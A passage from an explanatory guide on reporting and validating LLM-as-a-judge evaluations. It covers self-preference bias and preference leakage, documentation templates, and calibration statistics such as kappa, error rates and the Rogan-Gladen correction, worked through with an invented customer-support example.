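Readers need the decoding settings and the number of runs to judge how much the verdicts might change on a second attempt. If there were several runs, the company must also state how it combined them. For example, a borderline reply that passes 40% of single runs will pass a majority vote of three runs 35% of the time, but if one pass in three is enough, it will pass 78% of the time. The company must also state how it combined results across replies. If refund questions make up a tenth of real conversations but half of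 the sample, a plain average gives them five times the weight they have in real conversations.

Parsers make mistakes too. Camuffo and colleagues cite a study of multiple-choice tests in which models gave the right answer but the extraction code recorded the wrong one. The record should therefore give the parser's rule, the number of outputs it could not read, and what happened to them. Usami and colleagues also distinguish outputs that the software can read from outputs that make sense. If a judge writes a correctly formatted "PASS" for an empty reply, the parser will accept it even though the grade makes no sense.

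The report should also list the configurations that the company tried and dropped, so that a reader can tell whether 60% was the first result or the best of twelve. Camuffo and colleagues compare rewriting a prompt until it gives the desired result to p-hacking, which is rerunning a statistical analysis until something looks significant. Dropping a judge can be legitimate, and Awuni and colleagues show how to do it. They excluded Falcon 40B because it declared a tie in 88.5% of its comparisons, against an average of 3.4% for the judges they kept. They set the exclusion criteria before calculating any bias, and they put the results that include Falcon in an appendix.

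The last item is the calibration evidence: who supplied the reference labels, for how many answers, how the company chose those answers, and how often this configuration was wrong in each direction. Citing someone else's validation is a poor substitute. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings…* (2026) describes a dialogue judge built for five languages. Its developers compared it with human ratings only in English, where people had the least reason to doubt it.

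### When the judge and the assistant are related

The report should also say how the judge is related to the system it grades, because judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models.

A strong model deserves to win often, whoever is judging, so counting how often a judge picks its own model's answers can be a misleading way to measure self-preference. Awuni and colleagues show this using answers to 194 prompts from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in all. Each judge was a different model from the one that wrote its family's answers. When they compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for the other families' answers, it appeared to have a bias of 16 points, while the Yi judge appeared to have none.

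However, Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The Gemma judge did so by 8.4 points and the Llama judge by 3.4.

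Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used the same idea to test whether judges favour their own answers. They took eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising US doctors. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without names and in random order. For each answer, they calculated:

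self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A model that ranks its own answer third when the other judges rank it fifth on average has a self-preference of 2 places. The average self-preference was 1.22 places, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.26. All eight judges favoured their own answers, including some whose answers ranked among the weakest. The true effect may be larger, because the seven other judges include a model from the same developer, which may also favour the answer. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

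*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference bias persists even when a rubric is precise enough for a program to check every criterion. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if they or a model from the same family had written it. The bias was significantly worse in pairwise comparisons, but these gave much more reliable rankings than rubric marks in Anand's study, so evaluators face a trade-off.

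### Is it bias, or are the answers better?

Comparing judges on the same answer controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model with a preference for brevity will tend to write short answers and rank them highly. If doctors want short answers too, that model may be the best judge of the eight.

Human labels can help separate a judge's bias from real differences in quality. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two people agreed on a verdict in 266 of 400 comparisons, and taking their verdicts into account did not reduce the family preference. But their agreement was only moderate, so they could have missed small differences in quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, which stand in for the answers' real quality. Three other language models produced these judgments by vote, and they may have their own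 biases.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise another objection. A model that answers a question badly may also be bad at grading answers to it, so it may vote for its own bad answer because it can't tell that the other is better. To test this, they found questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer and measured the probability that the judge voted for that one. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

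Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. The result varied a lot between judges. On general instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers a 43.5% chance of winning, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance, but that was only 4.9 points more than it gave other models'.

We can't assume that 90% of the bias in every study is spurious. Roytburg and colleagues started with a measure on which a judge that tossed a coin would score 50%, so most of the bias they measured was bound to disappear. Ansari's and Awuni's measures already give such a judge a score of about zero, though neither can distinguish favouritism from an unusual but defensible standard.

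Telling the judge who wrote an answer can also change its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whoever had made it. In Ansari's experiment, however, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.094 places. Because the effect of a name is hard to predict, the easiest solution is to hide it and report that it was hidden. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) compared two systems for proposing research problems, masking the systems' names and using five judges from different providers.

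Hiding model names from a judge doesn't hide the models' writing style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave each word or part of a word in their own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, that they gave in other families' answers. When the researchers accounted for this familiarity statistically, the judges' preference for their own family shrank by 61%. Familiarity would explain how a judge can favour its own family's answers without identifying which model wrote them, though the researchers don't claim that it causes the preference.

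### When one model learned from the other

Many developers train new models on text from existing ones, which can make a judge favour a model from a different family. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The teacher models then judged pairs of these students on two benchmarks.

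The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges, as a proportion of that average rather than in percentage points. The table converts the scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini into win rates, assuming the student wins half of its contests on average.

| What the student learned from | Leakage score | Win rate with related judge | Win rate with other judge |
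|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 23.6% | 62% | 38% |
| Answers from a model that had learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% | 39% to 40% |
| Answers from a model in the judge's series | 8.9% | 54% | 46% |
| Answers from a newer series by the judge's developer | 2.8% | 51% | 49% |

The second row matters most for documentation. The preference was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate model, so a judge could be related to a company's model even if the company never used that judge's text. Asking the judge would not reveal the connection, since the three judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. A small classifier told the students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for the GPT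 and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so it is not inevitable. It also fell to 5.2% when students learned from the teachers' preferences between answers instead of imitating the answers. The models are old, so nobody should use the scores to correct a current result. But leakage rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and there was no share below which it clearly vanished.

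Calling the judge "independent" in the provenance record is too vague. The company should say whether the judge and the assistant are the same model, belong to the same family or come from the same developer, and whether either was trained on the other's outputs, directly or through another model. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the answer to the last part will often be "unknown". Using several judges from different families is sensible, although *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that this reduces self-preference bias without eliminating it.

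### LLJ Cards and two other formats

The most complete published template is *LLJ Cards*, which Chehbouni and colleagues released in September 2026. It follows two earlier formats that AI developers use widely: *Datasheets for Datasets*, a set of questions about how somebody created a dataset, and *Model Cards*, which does the same for models. The template has 45 questions on five cards:

- **Context** (9 questions) covers the application, the cases, the intended audience and the evaluators' own backgrounds.
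- **Evaluation Criteria** (9) asks for the definition of the concept, whose values it contains, and whether anybody should be measuring it at all.
- **LLJ Prototyping** (9) covers the models and prompts that the evaluators tested, the results, and how they decided when to stop.
- **LLJ Pipeline** (10) covers the final model, prompt, scoring method and cost.
- **LLJ Evaluation** (8) asks how the evaluators checked the scores and what harm wrong ones could do.

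Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from research on measurement and on the use of judges in summarisation, safety training and data labelling. The questions are sensible, but the paper reports no trial of whether people who complete the cards run better evaluations, or whether readers understand the results better.

The multilingual checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations* is much shorter and has a narrower purpose. It came out of a survey of 33 papers that used judges in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Ten of the papers used a GPT model as the only judge, and eight didn't compare the judge with human or other trusted labels. The checklist has four screening questions followed by eleven others, which are mostly about which languages the authors checked and who the human raters were. It doesn't cover the judge's version, prompt, decoding settings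 or parser.

In the first version of the judge datasheet, from June 2026, Usami and colleagues report measurements of the judge's behaviour, such as how often it prefers one of two identical answers. They give a sample size for every figure, and they mark anything they did not measure "N/A" and give a reason. If the prompt changes, they don't carry the old figures over. They also list the conclusions that their results do not support, which more evaluators should do.

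| Does the format ask for… | Cards | Checklist | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and access date? | Yes | No | No |
| Full prompt? | Yes | No | No |
| Processing of the judge's output? | Yes | No | Validity of outputs |
| Configurations tried and dropped? | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence that the judge is accurate? | Yes | Yes, for each language | Yes, on artificial test cases |
| Human raters' skills and conflicts of interest? | No | Yes | No |
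| Response to identical or empty answers? | No | No | Yes |
| Provider and quantisation? | No | No | No |
| Judge's relation to the evaluated system? | No | No | No |

All three formats require new evidence about the judge in the setting where it is used, rather than reliance on its reputation. But none of them requires a statement of how the judge is related to the evaluated system. The checklist covers conflicts of interest for human raters but not for the model. The support company could reasonably start with the cards, add the datasheet's counts of valid outputs, and check each language separately once it has Spanish-speaking customers. It would have to add fields of its own for the provider, the quantisation and the judge's relationship to the evaluated system.

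### A completed record

Here is a record for the support assistant. The models and figures are invented, and "Larch 3 Large" is judge A in the sensitivity analysis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 600 of 1,000 replies passed (60%). This is a raw score, with no correction for the judge's errors. |
| Replies | Random sample from English-language conversations in March 2026. |
| Judge | Larch 3 Large, version 2026-02-10, used on 8 April 2026. |
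| Provider and quantisation | The developer's own service. It does not disclose quantisation. |
| Proof of identity | Served name only. The service returned the requested name on every call. |
| Prompt and rubric | Full text in the appendix. Two support managers wrote the rubric, and an engineer from the assistant's team wrote the prompt. The judge sees the relevant company policy but not the assistant's name. |
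| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, with reasoning before the verdict and a limit of about 600 words. |
| Repeats | One run. In a second run on 200 replies, 12 verdicts changed. |
| Parser | Reads PASS or FAIL from the last line. If it finds neither, the software asks the judge once more and then counts a fail. Three replies needed a second call, and none remained unreadable. |
| Aggregation | Passes divided by 1,000. Every reply counts equally. |
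| Tried and dropped | Four earlier prompts, which passed between 52% and 66% of 100 replies from February. The final prompt agreed most often with staff labels for those replies. |
| Sensitivity analysis | Three judges and two wordings passed between 47% and 70% of replies to 200 questions. |
| Relation to the assistant | Same developer and family: the assistant runs on Larch 3 Small. The company also trained it on 8,000 replies from Larch 2 Large. The other two judges come from different developers, and any training links are unknown. |
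| Calibration evidence | Staff labelled 300 of the 1,000 replies, drawn at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 135 of the 150 replies that staff passed, and failed 105 of the 150 that staff failed. |

The entry on relations changes how we should read the sensitivity analysis. Judge A's pass rates lie between those of the other two judges, but it could still favour its own family, as even a severe judge can. A better test is whether judge A puts an assistant from its own family further ahead of an unrelated one than the other judges do. Suppose last year's assistant ran on an unrelated developer's model. Judge A put the new assistant 5.5 points ahead of it on average, while judges B and C put it 2.5 points ahead. The extra 3 points are consistent with judge A favouring its own family, but with only 200 questions they could easily be chance.

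### A shorter version

Few people will read 14 rows to interpret one percentage. This version could go directly under the figure:

> Larch 3 Large (version 2026-02-10) graded a random sample of 1,000 English-language replies from March 2026, once each, on 8 April 2026. It passed 600 (60%) and failed the other 400. It belongs to the same model family as our assistant. Our staff also graded 300 of the replies. The judge passed 135 of the 150 they passed and failed 105 of the 150 they failed. With other judges and prompt wordings, the pass rate ranged from 47% to 70%. We have not corrected the 60% for the judge's errors. The full prompt and rubric are on our website.

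The short version keeps what a reader needs to decide how far to trust the 60%, and leaves out most of what only someone repeating the evaluation would use. The details left out include the decoding settings, the parser's rule and the averaging method, provided that the company did one run, took a plain average and left no replies ungraded. If 50 replies had been unreadable, the short version should include how the company treated them. It can omit the provider and quantisation because the company used the developer's own service and could not find out the precision. If the company had used an open-weight model from an outside provider, it should include both.

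Leaving out the dropped prompts is harder to justify. The range from 47% to 70% shows how much the result depends on the configuration, but not whether the company searched for a flattering one. A company that publishes only the short version should keep the list of dropped prompts and give it to anyone who asks. If it tried a dozen prompts and chose the one with the highest pass rate, it should also say so under the figure.

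## How is a judge checked against human labels?

The provenance record for the support assistant includes one small experiment, in which staff labelled 300 of the 1,000 replies and the company compared their labels with the judge's verdicts. The value of such an experiment depends mostly on what the company does before it calculates anything.

### Designing the calibration study

The company first draws a random sample of the replies it wants to measure, since a judge's accuracy may differ on other material. The multilingual survey *Challenges and Recommendations* warns, for example, that judges often overestimate performance in languages with little training data.

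A random sample may contain few of the replies that matter most. Suppose a fifth of the assistant's bad replies are subtle ones, which are fluent and polite but get one clause of the refund policy wrong. If the judge catches 80% of the ordinary bad replies and only 30% of the subtle ones, it catches 70% overall (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30%). The company may want to add subtle replies to the sample to estimate that 30% more precisely. It then has to report them separately or weight them so that they still count for a fifth of the bad replies. If they made up half of the bad replies and were not reweighted, the judge would appear to catch only 55%.

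At least two staff members then label each reply independently, using the same rubric and policy documents as the judge. They don't see the judge's verdict, because some would defer to it and the study would count their deference as agreement. They record their first labels before discussing disagreements, so the company can measure how often its staff disagree. After the discussion, each reply gets a single reference label.

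The replies used to choose the prompt have to stay out of the test. The support company compared five prompts on 100 replies from February and kept the one that agreed most often with staff. Suppose each prompt's true rate of agreement with staff was 80%. On 100 replies, each measured rate would have a standard error of 4 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the five would score about 85% on average by luck alone. The 300 replies from March give a fair test because the company didn't use them to choose the prompt. If it reads the judge's mistakes on those 300 and rewrites the prompt to fix them, it needs new replies for the next test.

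### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

These are the results for the 300 replies:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Staff fail | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Total | 180 | 120 | 300 |

The judge and the staff gave the same label to 240 replies, so their exact agreement is 80%. That figure can be good or worthless, depending on how often two graders would agree by chance. Yet people often treat 80% as a pass mark. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper about safety training, defends its choice of GPT-4o as a judge partly by citing earlier work in which models and humans agreed about 80% of the time.

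If a judge and a member of staff each pass 90% of replies independently of each other, both pass 81% of the replies (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree on 82%, even though the judge's verdict gives no information about the person's.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, given how often each grader passes and fails replies:

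κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The unrelated graders have pₒ = 0.82 and pₑ = 0.82, so their kappa is 0. For the support judge, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6.

Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's errors are mostly bad replies passed or good replies failed, and it changes with the share of good replies even if the judge grades each kind as accurately as before. The true-positive and true-negative rates avoid both problems. The true-positive rate, q1, is the share of good replies that the judge passes, here 135 / 150, or 90%. The true-negative rate, q0, is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 105 / 150, or 70%. Youden's J is q1 + q0 − 1, which gives 0.6. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that ignores the replies.

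| Case | Truly good | Judge passes | Agreement | Kappa | q1 | q0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support judge | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.60 | 90% | 70% |
| Judge with the opposite errors | 50% | 40% | 80% | 0.60 | 70% | 90% |
| Support judge, better assistant | 95% | 87% | 89% | 0.34 | 90% | 70% |
| Unrelated graders | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0 | 90% | 10% |

The first two judges have the same agreement and kappa, yet one gives a pass rate of 60% and the other 40%. In the third row, the assistant has improved but the judge is unchanged. Agreement rises while kappa falls by almost half, so a company tracking either figure would wrongly think that its judge had changed.

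*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, provides a real example of very lopsided errors. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified 100% of the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt changed these rates to 74.4% and 55.6%, raising J from 0.05 to 0.30. If 90% of the proposals were sound, however, the first prompt would agree with the experts about 90% of the time and the second about 73%, so choosing by agreement would favour the prompt that approves almost everything.

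The error rates can also mislead. They are averages, so a judge with a q0 of 70% may still miss most of the subtle errors. And q0 depends only on the bad replies. If 5% of the replies were bad, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 of them, and changing a single verdict would move q0 by almost 7 points. With enough labels, though, a company can use q1 and q0 to correct its published pass rate.

For marks on a scale, evaluators usually report a correlation. As Sunkavalli's essays showed, a judge can take 100 points off every essay without changing its correlation with the human marks. Correlation can also hide which cases are hard for a judge. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries that people had already rated. They used a statistical model to estimate each summary's quality and each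 rater's severity, then measured how far the ratings differed from its predictions. They treat large differences as a sign that a summary was hard to judge.

The correlation between the models' and people's estimates was 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for difficulty. Coherence was harder for people to judge, while consistency with the article was harder for the models. When Cong and colleagues kept only the larger models and the expert raters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for difficulty was still only 0.09. The support company therefore can't assume that its staff will recognise which verdicts need a second look, because a reply that seems easy to them may be one that the judge often gets wrong.

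### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. The judges compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected answer in each pair.

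On MT-Bench, exact agreement with the human labels ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. Chance can explain only part of the gap. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), and if graders agreed by chance a third of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

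Ties probably explain most of the rest. The agreement figures exclude comparisons that the human called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to agreement of about 67% on all comparisons. So the judges were good at choosing the winner when people saw one, but apparently much worse at recognising ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that the formula gives when chance agreement is one half.

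A judge's success on one benchmark was a poor guide to its success on another. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. All 21 judges were within 0.14 of each other on MT-Bench, while on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A company that chose its judge by MT-Bench rank would be relying on tiny differences in how well judges predict preferences, and might choose one that is bad at spotting factual errors.

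The study also shows that a judge can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues had some of the judges grade the same pairs several times. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. These two judges were also the most affected by the order of the answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would have picked the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points, and Gemini's by 12.5.

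Norman and colleagues recommend that evaluators report kappa alongside exact agreement, present pairs in both orders, repeat the grading at least three times and use at least two different kinds of benchmark. That is a sensible minimum, but it can't replace labels from the company's own conversations. The researchers switched off or limited the judges' built-in reasoning where they could, so their results apply to judges with little or no such reasoning. The same models might do better when they can think before answering.

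### Can a judge replace a human labeller?

None of these statistics has an obvious pass mark. One possible standard is how well a person does the same task. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares four judges with a panel of human reviewers on 70 research proposals, and uses individual reviewers' agreement with the panel as its benchmark. For example, a judge that agreed with the panel 70% of the time would look poor if individual reviewers reached 90%, but good if they reached 65%.

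Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a statistical test. It asks whether a judge predicts the opinions of a group at least about as well as a member of that group does. It works like this:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside, say Ana. For each item, the evaluator calculates how well Ana's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the judge's label matches them. With pass/fail labels, this is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label.
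3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as Ana did, and the share on which Ana matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
4. A significance test checks whether the judge's share is higher than Ana's minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the judge being cheaper and faster than a person. It is larger for experts (0.2) than for crowd workers (0.1), because experts' time costs more.
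5. The evaluator repeats this with each of the other people set aside and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label 100 replies, and the judge and Ana are compared on how closely they match Ben and Chloe. They tie on 80 replies, the judge is closer on 8, and Ana is closer on 12. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 88% and Ana 92%, which puts the judge 4 points behind, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The judge passes if the margin is 20 points, because the data rule out a shortfall that large, but fails if it is 10. The margin can decide the result, so the company should choose it before looking at the labels.

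Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets of text and images, each labelled by 3 to 13 people, using six models and four ways of prompting them. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. This is a generous standard, because an evaluator usually has one judge and needs to know whether that one passes. Models such as GPT-4o did better than the open models of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped, but asking the model to reason step by step did not bring a similar benefit.

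A pass supports using the tested configuration of the judge in place of one more labeller of the same kind, on the same kind of item. Calderon and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers can rely on the labels of a judge that passes, but a pass doesn't show that the labels are right. The test is easier to pass when the labellers are unreliable. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all tossed coins, a judge that tossed a coin would almost always pass with the margin set at 20 points.

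Passing the test also doesn't justify the company's 60%. The test compares the judge with one person at a time, but the judge would replace everybody. If Ana is lenient and Ben is strict, their leanings partly cancel out when they share the work, whereas the judge's leaning affects all 1,000 replies. So the company still needs q1 and q0.

### When the human labels are wrong

Every method so far uses human labels as the standard. Suppose staff mislabel 10% of the replies. A perfect judge would agree with 90% of their labels, while a judge that copied all their mistakes would agree with 100%, so choosing the judge with the higher agreement would mean choosing the worse one.

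As the evaluated systems improve, human labels are more likely to be wrong where the judge is right. For example, the assistant might correctly tell a customer that they have a legal right to return faulty goods after the company's 30-day return period. If the staff labeling the replies don't know that law, they will fail this one. A judge that applies the law correctly will pass it, and the calibration study will count that as the judge's error.

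In other cases, the judge and the human label differ but neither is wrong. The support rubric requires a next step, and staff could reasonably disagree about whether a link to the general contact page counts. Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that evaluators usually make raters choose a single rating even when the raters consider several correct. If people tend to choose "pass" in such cases and the judge tends to choose "fail", they will appear to disagree about replies for which both would have accepted either rating.

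Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking people to mark every rating they consider reasonable. In their experiments on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen using ordinary single-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using these fuller labels. The company could adopt the suggestion with little work by adding a "could be either" option to the labelling form and no longer counting the judge's verdict as an error on replies marked that way.

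Another option is to keep all the labels instead of taking a majority vote. If three of five staff pass a reply, its reference label becomes 60%, and a judge that is certain about it looks overconfident. This preserves minority opinions, but it requires many labels per reply and gives a careless mistake the same weight as a considered objection.

It is hard to tell whether people disagree because of a mistake or missing information, or because their judgments differ, without asking them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, recorded researchers discussing their disagreements about research proposals and used a language model to sort the reasons. About a third of the disagreements came from misreading the proposal, confusing text, or not knowing about earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would generalise, or from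 different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Discussion can resolve the first group, but there is no obvious way for it to resolve the second, and perhaps it shouldn't.

### An expert panel, and models that couldn't match it

*TASTE* tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It also shows how much work usable expert labels take. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each of 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. They first worked alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

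The initial preferences were almost useless, because researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident. Comparing researchers with colleagues from the other pair is important because two people who have just talked to each other may agree out of politeness, but that would not make them agree with someone who wasn't part of the discussion.

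Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The filter makes the labels cleaner but narrows the test, because it leaves out the close decisions that researchers often face. *TASTE* therefore measures whether models can recognise clear differences, as judged by ten people.

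Even on the clear cases, the models did badly. The best of the 19 tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%. Fable 5's lead over chance is small, since a model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger than this range implies, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals.

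Newer and stronger models were not clearly better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both recent when the benchmark came out in August 2026, did no better than chance. A more capable model evidently doesn't necessarily judge research as these experts do, so a company that switches to one still needs to calibrate it.

The models clearly caused some of the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Contrary to the rubric, the models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points, but this test covered only 18 pairs.

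The labels are open to criticism too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. A model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right, and the benchmark could not show it.

### Checking against results

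The best way to settle such a dispute is to see how the research turns out. Baig and colleagues list other studies that measure research taste by later citations, whether and where a paper was published, or experimental results. Citations and publication still depend on other researchers' opinions, so experimental results are the most independent check of the three.

A test based on experimental results could also show a model beating the experts. On *TASTE*, a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

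Results are not always available, however. Baig and colleagues note that much safety research concerns the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can check today which proposal would have helped most. When evaluators have to rely on human labels, they can use more than one set. *SoundnessBench* plans to grade the same model predictions against labels derived from a machine-learning conference's reviews and against labels from experts who saw only the proposal. If a judge does well against one set and badly against the other, its apparent accuracy depends on whose labels are used.

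### Agreeing with people and measuring helpfulness

A judge could agree with the staff on every reply and still not measure helpfulness. Suppose both pass any polite reply that links to the returns form, without checking that the link works. If the link is broken, the calibration study will still show q1 and q0 at 100%, even though customers with broken parcels can't reach the form.

The study can only show how well the judge reproduces the staff's labels. Those labels may not capture helpfulness if the rubric defines it poorly or the staff couldn't see enough to judge it. To check, the company needs evidence from outside the labelling exercise. It could ask customers whether the definition leaves out anything they care about, and count how many had to write again about the same problem within a week, comparing similar questions so that hard cases don't distort the result. If customers who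 received passing replies wrote back just as often as those who received failing ones, the company would have good reason to doubt its definition of helpfulness, however well the judge and the staff agreed.

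## How should the judge's errors enter the published figure?

On the 300 replies that the company's staff labelled, the judge passed 90% of the good ones (q1 = 0.9) and failed 70% of the bad ones (q0 = 0.7). If we take the staff's labels as correct, we can use these two rates to estimate the actual share of good replies from the judge's 60% pass rate.

Suppose that half of the assistant's replies are good. Out of 1,000 replies, 500 are good, and the judge passes 450 of them. The other 500 are bad, and it wrongly passes 150. That makes 600 passes, which is the company's raw score. In general, if θ is the true share of good replies, the expected raw score p is:

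p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

For this judge, p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. An assistant that never helped anyone would score 30%, and a perfect one would score 90%. The raw score is too high for any assistant whose true share is below 75% and too low for any assistant above it. Differences also shrink, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the raw score by only 6.

The bias can be large. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. On the nine-point scale, a 7 meant that the response was just good enough to use without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of responses a 7 or higher, while the judges gave between 3.0% and 97.9% of responses such a mark. A judge whose average is nearly right can still get the pass rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's marks were only 0.12 points above the workers' on average,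 but so many of its marks fell close to the pass mark that its pass rate was 17 percentage points higher than theirs.

### Correcting the raw score

Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. For the support assistant, it gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60, or 50%.

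The denominator is Youden's J. If J is 0, no formula can recover θ from the judge's pass rate. If J is small, the division magnifies every error in the other numbers. The interval therefore has to include the uncertainty in q0 and q1 as well as in p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with the delta method, which estimates how far a small error in each input would move the result:

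variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge graded, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. The formula assumes the two sets don't overlap. The company's 1,000 replies include the 300 labelled ones, so n is 700. The judge passed 420 of those 700, or 60%.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Variance |
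|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.6 × 0.4 / 700 | 0.00034 |
| Judge's error rate on bad replies | 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 150 | 0.00035 |
| Judge's error rate on good replies | 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 150 | 0.00015 |
| Total | | 0.00084 |
| Total divided by J² | 0.00084 / 0.6² | 0.0023 |

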